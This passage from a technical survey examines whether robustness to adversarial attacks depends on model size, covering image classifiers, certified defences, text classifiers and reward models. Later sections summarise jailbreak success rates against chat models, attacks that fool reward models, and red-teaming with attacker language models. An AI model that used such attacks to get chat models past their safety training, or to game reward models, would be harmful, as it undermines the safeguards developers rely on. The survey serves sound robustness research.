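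The reason is similar to the one in Nakkiran's first task. Ignoring constants, each coordinate of an example is a true value of about 1 plus noise of about d^(1/4), or 7.4. A learner that averages n examples gets each true value wrong by about 7.4/√n. The effects of these errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs but add up under attack. The errors shrink to the size of the true values only when n reaches about 55.

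The best classifier for this task is linear, so extra capacity doesn't help. Real images are much more complicated, but Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a large robust generalization gap, which also suggests a lack of data.

Later experiments suggest that size and data work best together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained vision transformers on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. To make this affordable, they first trained each network on small images with one or two PGD steps, and then briefly on full-size images with three. The table gives robust accuracy under 20 PGD steps for two of their networks, ViT-L and ViT-H, which has about twice as many parameters:

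| Training data | ViT-L | ViT-H | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1.3 million images) | 54.7% | 54.9% | 0.2 points |
| ImageNet-21K added (13 million images), longer training | 58.3% | 60.5% | 2.2 points |

Doubling the network barely improved robust accuracy on the smaller dataset, but clearly improved it on the dataset with ten times as many images. Training was also about three times as long in the second row, so the extra images may not explain the whole difference. But switching ViT-L to the larger dataset without training it for longer raised its robust accuracy by 1.4 points, seven times the gain from doubling its size on the smaller dataset.

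The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues can't describe this pattern, because its size term doesn't depend on the amount of data. They did see signs of the pattern, since their smallest network did worse than the formula predicted on large, high-quality datasets, apparently because it was too small to fit them. They therefore excluded from the fit all networks below 100 million parameters that were trained on more than 10 million high-quality images. Including these runs changed the constants only slightly, and the 79-million-parameter network did about as well as predicted despite being below the size cutoff. Still, the formula probably overestimates how well very small networks do with a lot of data.

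Wang, Li and colleagues later trained networks on DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Their largest network, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network, which had 197 million. Training it took about twelve times as much compute. Size, data and training length all increased, so we can't attribute the 11.4-point gain to size alone. A ViT-H trained on the same data reached 69.8% with about 60% of the compute, which suggests that most of the gain did not require a billion parameters.

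### The most robust networks in 2026

The CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench has hardly changed since 2024. The WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues was in first place in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it there in June. When Bunzel counted the leaderboard's networks in July, none was from later than 2024. These are the standard WideResNets in the top ten:

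| Rank | Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million | 73.71% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | 71.59% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 70.69% |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 20 million | 67.73% |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 20 million | 67.31% |

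The networks ranked fifth and tenth come from the same 2023 paper. The larger one has about seven times as many parameters and its robust accuracy is 3.4 points higher, but it was also trained on more synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 from that paper ranks first, with 42.67% robust accuracy.

The leaderboard does not include every strong result. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 with a ViT-L, which is about as large as WideResNet-70-16, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Their experiments also separate size from training length:

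| Network | Passes (50,000 images each) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

ViT-L has roughly three times as many parameters as ViT-B and takes about three times as long per training step. The networks in the second and third rows therefore used about the same amount of training compute, and the smaller one is slightly more robust. As with the WideResNets, using the whole compute budget for size did not give the most robust network.

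Data mattered far more than either. In a separate test, Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B for 1,000 passes with different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with only the real CIFAR-10 images to 73.77% with 90% synthetic images, with no change in model size. Vision transformers need a lot of data, so the gain would probably be smaller for a WideResNet.

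On ImageNet, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, half a percentage point above the billion-parameter network of Wang, Li and colleagues. It too attributes its result to combining synthetic data with larger networks.

### A stronger effect of size without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found that model size affected robustness much more than the amount of training data did. They compared 36 existing image models rather than training their own. The models had about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers altered images in six ways, including random colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, corruptions such as noise, and artistic versions of the same objects.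 They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of a model's originally correct answers that become wrong.

Zimmerli and colleagues found that the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. Their fitted line gives a success rate of about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 points. Because larger models usually have more training data, the researchers also fitted both factors together. The effect of size was then 12.5 points and the effect of data less than half a point.

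None of these attacks uses gradients to search for a network's weak points, so a low success rate doesn't imply robustness to PGD or AutoAttack. Even an ordinarily trained network would probably give most images the same labels after random changes of the same size, though it has almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The figures therefore don't contradict the importance of data in adversarial training.

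The comparison is also observational. The models come from different developers and differ in architecture, training method and data quality, and the largest ones may have had more careful training. DINOv2-G, which had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models did almost as well but used about 155 times as much data. The number of images is therefore a poor measure of how useful a dataset is, which may be why data appears to matter so little.

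Comparing models within one family avoids some of these problems. The four DINOv2 models, which range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, all used the same 142 million images, and the larger ones were generally more robust. This makes it more likely that size itself helps against ordinary image changes. Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work whether size helps as much against an attacker who can use the network's gradients.

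## Networks whose robustness is proved

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. Certified accuracy counts a test image only if the network classifies it correctly and a proof shows that no change within the radius alters the predicted label.

Certified accuracy is a separate test of whether robustness requires size, because the network must be both robust and simple enough for a proof method to confirm it. Checking exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at a given image is NP-complete, so practical methods for large networks use bounds that take less computation but fail to certify some images where the network is robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a network can be robust without being certifiable, or certifiable without being robust. For example, the distance from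 an image to a linear classifier's boundary is easy to calculate but may be tiny.

Extra size can therefore raise certified accuracy by restoring capacity that the constraints needed for a proof take away. It can also lower certified accuracy, even if the network is just as robust, because small errors add up over more units and layers and loosen the bounds.

### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

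If a network's scores have a known Lipschitz constant L, its label for an image can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$r=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The formula includes √2 because an attacker can lower one score and raise another at the same time. If L = 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, r is 0.283, just enough to certify the image at 72/255. The usual radii for these networks on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, all smaller than the radius of 0.5 used in the standard ℓ2 attack test.

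A large margin does not guarantee robustness if L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24.

Calculating L exactly is infeasible for large networks, so these methods multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. The product is an upper bound on L, but it can be much too high. If each layer's constant overstates its real effect by 5%, the product is 1.8 times too high after 12 layers and 4.8 times too high after 32. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a layer's input without changing distances.

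### Networks that could not fit their training data

For years, making Lipschitz-bounded networks larger brought little benefit. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, started from a residual design whose gains shrank beyond about 12 blocks and 512 channels, even though a network of that size still couldn't fit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspected that loose bounds were the cause. Training keeps the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants small, so if that product overestimates the constant of the whole network, the network ends up smoother than it needs to be and loses capacity.

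Adding eight fully connected layers near the output raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%, while adding sixteen gave only 73.7%. A better way of keeping the eight layers orthogonal raised accuracy to 75.6%, and better use of generated images raised it to 78.1%. The final design reached only 69.2% when trained on real images alone, so generated images added about 9 points.

Hu, Leino and colleagues think these images help because they are easier to classify, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for learning a robust boundary. But the underfitting may also have come from too little training. The networks in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* had L = 1 and still fit CIFAR-10 robustly after 3,000 passes. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that, of all the settings tested with generated images,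 the number of passes had the most consistent effect on certified accuracy, and that larger models also helped.

### Up to two billion parameters

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made much larger networks affordable. Their training method updates orthogonal matrices directly, and their network replaces convolutions with simple shifts of some channels to neighbouring positions. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results:

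| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute the lower certified accuracy to robust overfitting. Looser bounds are a less likely cause, since the larger network did better at every radius with generated images. Architecture also matters. An older design with 236 million parameters reached 64.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, less than the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt.

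On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 40.3% with a billion parameters and 41.2% with two billion. At a radius of 1, the figures were 21.1% and 22.4%. The best earlier network in the comparison had 86 million parameters and reached 37.6% at 36/255, or 40.7% with generated images. Generated images helped the small network about as much as a twelvefold increase in size would have.

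Experiments on 400 ImageNet classes compared widening a network with deepening it, using certified accuracy at a radius of 1. The starting network had 32 layers, a width of 2,048 and an accuracy of 26.2%. Doubling its parameters raised accuracy to 28.2% when the network was widened, but only to 26.9% when layers were added. The effect of going deeper still is unclear, because the paper lists both 26.8% and 28.9% for a network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048.

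Quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. The share of correct answers that could be proved robust rose only from 57% to 58%, so most of the benefit was a general gain in accuracy, as with networks tested by attack. In these newer Lipschitz networks, the benefit of added capacity outweighs the harm from looser bounds, provided there is enough training data.

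The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on rounding throughout the process. They also describe another kind of Lipschitz network whose flawed certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius where adversarial examples existed.

### Are Lipschitz networks less expressive?

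Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that a Lipschitz constraint does not make a classifier less expressive, contrary to the common view. Any ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and dividing all its scores by L gives a network with a constant of at most 1 that labels every image as the original did. They also trained a network with L = 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

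One explanation for the poor accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks is the loss function. Cross-entropy rewards large differences between scores, which a network with L = 1 can't produce for images close to the boundary. Multiplying the scores by a constant τ before calculating the loss solves this. A high τ lets the network fit difficult images with small margins, while a low τ favours large margins but reduces accuracy. With a suitable loss, a network of about 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *LiST* (2026) also treats this scaling as a change in L, but argues that fixing L at 1 often prevents the large margins that certification needs.

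The argument is correct about labels, but it doesn't provide a way to get a useful certificate. Suppose an ordinary network has L = 1,000 and a margin of 10 on some image. Dividing its scores by 1,000 reduces L to 1 and the margin to 0.01, which leaves the certified radius unchanged at about 0.007.

Béthune and colleagues prove that for essentially any division of the inputs into two classes, some function with L = 1 produces it, but they don't show how many parameters a network needs to represent that function. Their small network has higher clean accuracy than the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without generated images. This suggests that Lipschitz networks need extra capacity mainly to combine accuracy with large margins, although the two networks' training also differed in other ways.

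Béthune and colleagues also conclude that such a network can be any size without risk of overfitting if the margin is chosen well, because its VC dimension is finite for any fixed margin, whatever the network's size. But for inputs with 3,072 pixel values and margins below 1, their lower bound puts this VC dimension above 10^3000. A VC dimension that large doesn't rule out overfitting on 50,000 training images, and the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt did overfit.

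### Corners that are hard to certify

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) gives a reason why certification takes more capacity than robustness alone. Suppose a point belongs to one class if both its coordinates are negative and to the other class otherwise. The score max(x₁, x₂) has this boundary, and its Lipschitz constant L is 1. With a single score, the certified radius is the size of the score divided by L. The point (0.8, 0.8) is 1.13 from the nearest part of the boundary, the corner at (0, 0), but its certified radius is only 0.8.

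A network can certify the full distance only if its score's contour lines curve around the corner. ReLU networks and most Lipschitz networks can only approximate a curve with flat pieces, which takes extra units. The problem is worse in high dimensions because, at a corner where d perpendicular surfaces meet, a point can be up to √d times the required distance from the boundary (about 55 times for CIFAR-10) and still not be certified.

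Two hidden units can represent the corner-shaped boundary in the two-dimensional example. But when Leino trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden units on data arranged around this corner, only the largest came close to 100% certified accuracy. This extra capacity would be needed in addition to any minimum set by the law of robustness.

The hundredfold increase may partly reflect how hard it is to train small networks. The maximum of ten linear functions, with gradients of length 1 in directions 10 degrees apart, has the same boundary and certifies at least 99.6% of the true distance around the corner. Image classifiers need rounded contours only near actual images, so we can't infer from the toy result how much larger they must be. Leino proves that the limitation disappears if the score can be any Lipschitz function, and suggests smooth activation functions as an alternative to adding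 units.

### Following a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies against ℓ∞ attacks. It starts with the interval of values that each pixel can take and calculates an interval for every unit, layer by layer. If the intervals entering a linear layer with weights W and biases b have centres c and half-widths r, the intervals leaving it have

$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

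where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. The method certifies an image if the final intervals show that the correct class always has the highest score.

The intervals don't account for how units depend on each other. Suppose two inputs can each vary by 0.1, one unit computes their sum and another their difference. Each unit can vary by 0.2, so IBP allows the total of the two units to vary by 0.4. But the second input cancels out of that total, so it can vary by only 0.2. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) call the ratio of the true range to the calculated one "tightness". In this example it is 0.5.

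In a random two-layer linear network, tightness provably falls in proportion to 1/√width. With 500 hidden units, it is about 0.056. Adding depth reduces tightness much more, because the losses multiply. With seven layers at least that wide, tightness is at most about 0.0002.

Training a network to have good interval bounds reverses most of this. In a small CIFAR-10 network, tightness at 8/255 was 0.977 after IBP training and 0.007 after PGD training, but clean accuracy was 42.2% with IBP and 69.3% with PGD. Exact intervals require the contributions along different paths through the network to have matching signs, so that none cancel out. For two layers that turn 100 numbers into 100 others, with no zero weights, this means that only 199 of the 10,000 signs in their combined effect can be chosen freely. Extra width can make up for some of the lost capacity.

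Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers at 2/255, and certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. When they instead varied the width of a seven-layer network from half to 16 times the usual value, it kept rising, though by less each time. The gains on CIFAR-10 test images were small:

| Training method | Radius | Certified, usual width | Certified, double width |
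|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| IBP-R (intervals as a mild penalty) | 2/255 | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| SABR (a smaller box around an attacked image) | 2/255 | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 34.12% | 34.95% |

The added capacity of a wider network therefore narrowly outweighs its looser bounds, but beyond seven layers the drawbacks of keeping the bounds tight outweigh the benefit of depth. The paper states that width helped in every setting, but plain IBP at 8/255 got slightly worse. Differences this small could also come from tuning. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that many published results came from poorly tuned settings, and that recent progress was smaller than reported, especially at larger radii.

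### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common labels, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.64, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives 1.16. Since the program estimates these probabilities from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%.

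The noise alone makes the vote smooth. Brau and colleagues explain that the vote probabilities, once converted by Φ⁻¹, have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any underlying network, so extra layers or units can't loosen the bound. A larger network helps if it classifies noisy images more reliably. Leino suggests that smoothing may also succeed partly because it turns flat pieces into curves.

Recent versions of smoothing use large pretrained networks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model that removes the noise with a large ImageNet classifier that has 88.6% clean accuracy. In a comparison by Hu, Leino and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, against 43.0% for the original 2019 version and 52.2% for their own Lipschitz network. These systems differ in much more than size, so the comparison doesn't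 isolate the effect of size. Training matters even when the classifiers are equally large. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better ImageNet results than two diffusion-based methods whose classifier had the same number of parameters.

Measuring the effect of size precisely would take a lot of computation, because smoothing runs the network thousands of times or more for each image. Most studies therefore certify at most 1,000 test images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used 250. With 250 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is more than LipNeXt gained on ImageNet by doubling from one to two billion parameters.

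## Evidence from text classifiers and language models

Someone attacking a text classifier can't shift every part of the input slightly, because a word either stays the same or becomes a different word. Experiments on text therefore usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the attacker may add or replace, instead of setting a perturbation radius. Most report the attack success rate rather than robust accuracy.

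Most text classifiers start out as language models trained on large amounts of text, so a bigger model may differ from a smaller one in what it has learned about language as well as in its capacity.

### Size without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models from two families into classifiers. The Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and all learned from the same 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and learned from far more text.

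The six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. One attack chose the tokens at random, one used gradients to choose them, and one searched for them without gradients. The added tokens didn't change the correct answer, since a spam email with ten strange words at the end is still spam.

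Small models did well on unaltered text. The smallest Pythia model detected spam with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the largest, which has about 1,500 times as many parameters. On film reviews, the smallest had 86.1% accuracy and the largest 95.5%. But the gradient attack on reviews succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.

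The language tasks give mixed evidence that robustness needs more size than accuracy does. The film reviews alone would be stronger evidence for this than any of the image experiments, but the other tasks don't support it. On spam, the attack was more successful at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and on word lengths size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

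Robustness also depends heavily on chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, fine-tuned copies of each model saved at slightly different points near the end of pretraining. Changing the copy or the random seed could affect robustness more than a doubling of model size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase did.

Size helped consistently in only one test, which measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models still refused harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models, unlike the classifiers, had received safety training.

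### What adversarial training changes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. But each round takes more computation in a larger model, and the total was also higher. The largest Pythia model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, yet the largest still used roughly a hundred times as much computation. Learning more from each example matters most when attacked texts are scarce, for instance because people have to write them.

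With enough rounds of adversarial training, the attack success rate fell below 5% at every model size, even 7.6 million parameters. This is evidence against the impossibility claim for these tasks and attacks. Large models that were more robust at the start kept their lead, but adversarial training didn't widen it.

Size mattered more when the attack differed from the one used in training:

| Change of attack after training | Result |
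|---|---|
| From the gradient attack to the weaker search without gradients | Models of all sizes stayed robust |
| From random tokens to the gradient attack | Small models gained more than large ones |
| From the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| From the end of the text to the beginning | No model stayed reliably robust |

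The 2024 version reported the opposite of the second row, with only the larger models benefiting. The later experiments cover more sizes, but the reversal is a reason not to rely too much on this result. The last two rows suggest that the models partly learn where to expect the attack, and that large models learn a somewhat more general rule.

### Does the attacker or the defender gain more from compute?

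To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relationship is roughly

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where A is the attacker's compute for one input, D is the defender's training compute, and c and s are constants fitted to the results. The exponent s was below 1 for every model. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the adversarial training would force the attacker to spend only 1.41 times as much, and a hundredfold increase would force only a tenfold one. When both sides double their compute, the attacker therefore comes out ahead. The exponent was even lower against attacks that the model had not trained on.

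For any given amount of adversarial training, larger models take more compute to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. That is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters and mainly from easy tasks such as spam detection.

The comparison also leaves out the compute used for pretraining. In one test, adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much compute as pretraining reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 50% to under 10%. A defender who had to pretrain a larger model would use far more compute for the extra size than for the adversarial training. However, this attacker has to use more compute for each input, while the defender trains once to protect them all.

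### Search engines and reward models

Adversarial training also made the effect of size more regular in dense retrieval, a search method that represents queries and documents as lists of numbers and ranks documents by similarity. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) tested BERT language models with 0.5 to 82 million parameters. The attacker replaced words in a document with synonyms to raise its rank.

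With ordinary training, the results were too noisy to fit a scaling law. After adversarial training, a power law in model size explained 91% of the variation in robustness, and one in the amount of training data explained 99.5%. For model size, the fitted loss on attacked rankings is

$$\left(\frac{694{,}000}{N}\right)^{1.14}+0.22$$

where N is the number of parameters. Going from 10 to 82 million parameters lowers this loss by only about 0.04, from 0.27 to 0.22. The corresponding formula for ordinary rankings gives a drop of about 0.10. The two tests use different sets of competing documents, so the losses aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign here that robust ranking needs the larger model. As in the scaling laws for images, more data helped as well.

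Reward models provide a clearer counterexample to the trend claim. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three reward models from one series, none of which is known to have had adversarial training. The table shows attack success rates:

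| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Edits guided by gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| An unrelated sentence added | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

In the first three rows, the attacker edits a bad answer until it scores higher than a good one, and the middle-sized model resists best. In the last row, the attack succeeds if an irrelevant sentence raises the score of a good answer, which happens more than four times as often with the largest model as with the smallest. These results show that a larger reward model can be easier to fool, but they don't prove that size does harm, because there is only one model per size and the models are built on two versions of Llama.

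Training had a much larger effect than size. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model against several attacks at once. The success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.03% for added sentences and from 95.3% to 64.7% for gradient-guided edits. Accuracy on ordinary answers fell by only 0.4 points.

As with images, weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. A short search for edits succeeded against one adversarially trained search model 9% of the time, but a longer search succeeded 78% of the time.

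### A theorem about learning from examples

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) give a theoretical reason why size might help even without adversarial training. They study in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Their simplified model has a single layer of linear attention. Each task is a hidden list of d weights, and each example's output is the weighted sum of its inputs plus noise.

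The attacker may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. Leaving out small terms, the theorem limits the resulting increase in error to

$$C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where m is the width of an attention head, N is now the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. If the first term dominates, making m four times as large doubles the shift that the model can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safe distance grows in proportion to √m.

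This growth can't continue forever under their bound, because the second term doesn't contain m, so a very wide model still has a limit set by the number of examples. More fundamentally, the proof assumes the factor √(d/m). The lemma meant to supply it limits how sensitive the predictions are to the task, but that limit doesn't depend on m. The researchers checked their derivation with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. However, the theorem includes the scaling with m as a condition on one of its constants, so the check doesn't explain why wider models should have it.

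They also tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They reversed the labels of some examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of reversed labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. These are the results with four examples, for the models that could do the task at all:

| Family | Parameters | Share of reversed labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (chat versions) | 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | 0.37, 0.40, 0.60, 0.57 |
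| Cerebras-GPT | 111, 256 and 590 million, 1.3 billion | 0.13, 0.27, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Pythia | 1.4 and 6.9 billion | 0.31, 0.22 |

The largest model is not the most robust in any of the three families. Zhang and colleagues report that a power law fits the three smaller Qwen2.5 models with an R² of 0.999, but the figures in the table give only about 0.77. They suggest that the 3-billion-parameter model does best because it has more layers than the largest one.

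The test also doesn't match the theorem closely, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the theorem doesn't cover shifts that reverse labels. The highest scores are hard to interpret, since a model that learned the task only from its examples should start giving wrong answers once most of the labels are wrong. If it stays accurate with 60% of them reversed, it is probably ignoring the examples and relying on what it learned earlier. (Zhang and colleagues also write that they reversed at most half the labels, which is inconsistent with a score of 0.60.) The experiment is therefore weak evidence that larger models are safer, and we can infer little from it about attacks that change the words of an input.

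### Jailbreak tests on chat models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreak success rates from different tests often can't be compared. Comparing model sizes within one study is safer.

Some studies find that larger language models are much harder to jailbreak. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded 70.8% of the time against the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% with 7 billion and 12.6% with 72 billion. In the Llama family, the rate fell from 65.6% with 1 billion parameters to 17.4% with 70 billion. Large models were still far from safe, since jailbreaks multiplied the odds of success by about 8 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, compared with plain harmful requests. For the smallest,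 they multiplied the odds by about 18.

The evidence is less clear in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026). Larger models tended to be more robust, but with only seven models the trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded more often against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters (62.0%) than against a Llama model with 3 billion (30.8%). In a small test of defences, adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered the success rate against the Mistral model from 50% to 10%, although the researchers didn't check whether it also made the model refuse harmless requests.

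*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analysed a large public attack competition and found little consistent link between a model's capability and its robustness. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as ten times as large as GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack.

Differences in safety training could explain much of this disagreement. Models in one family probably receive similar training, so robustness should rise with size within the family if larger models learn more from each example, as they did in the experiments of Howe and colleagues. Training varies more between companies, which can hide the effect of size.

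*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models to attack other language models and measured capability by scores on a knowledge and reasoning test. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was more capable and less often when the target was. A model of fixed size may therefore become less safe as attackers get access to better models.

### More reasoning instead of more parameters

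A language model can also use extra compute by writing out more reasoning before it answers. It performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens does about as much arithmetic as one with 10 billion that writes 100. Longer reasoning could replace the extra parameters if it made the small model equally robust. This would be useful for classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs, because their running cost limits their size.

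Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, more robust to attacks. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training for the tasks. There were important exceptions where more reasoning didn't help.

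Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract it or exploit the tools a model uses while reasoning. The evidence from the public attack competition was inconclusive.

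The benefit of extra reasoning also seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and reports that it adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for example from adversarial training. A small model without such training would then benefit least, even though it most needs a substitute for size.

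## Experiments that shrink robust networks

Pruning cuts a small network out of a large robust one, and distillation trains a small network to copy a large one. If either produces a more robust network than training the small one alone, part of the size requirement comes from training rather than from limited capacity. (The law of robustness still applies to the small network if it fits noisy labels.)

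The comparison is cleanest when both small networks have the same shape. This is possible when whole filters are removed, because the result is an ordinary narrow network. Removing individual weights instead leaves a wide network whose weights are mostly zero, and no narrow network matches it exactly.

### Cutting filters from a wider network

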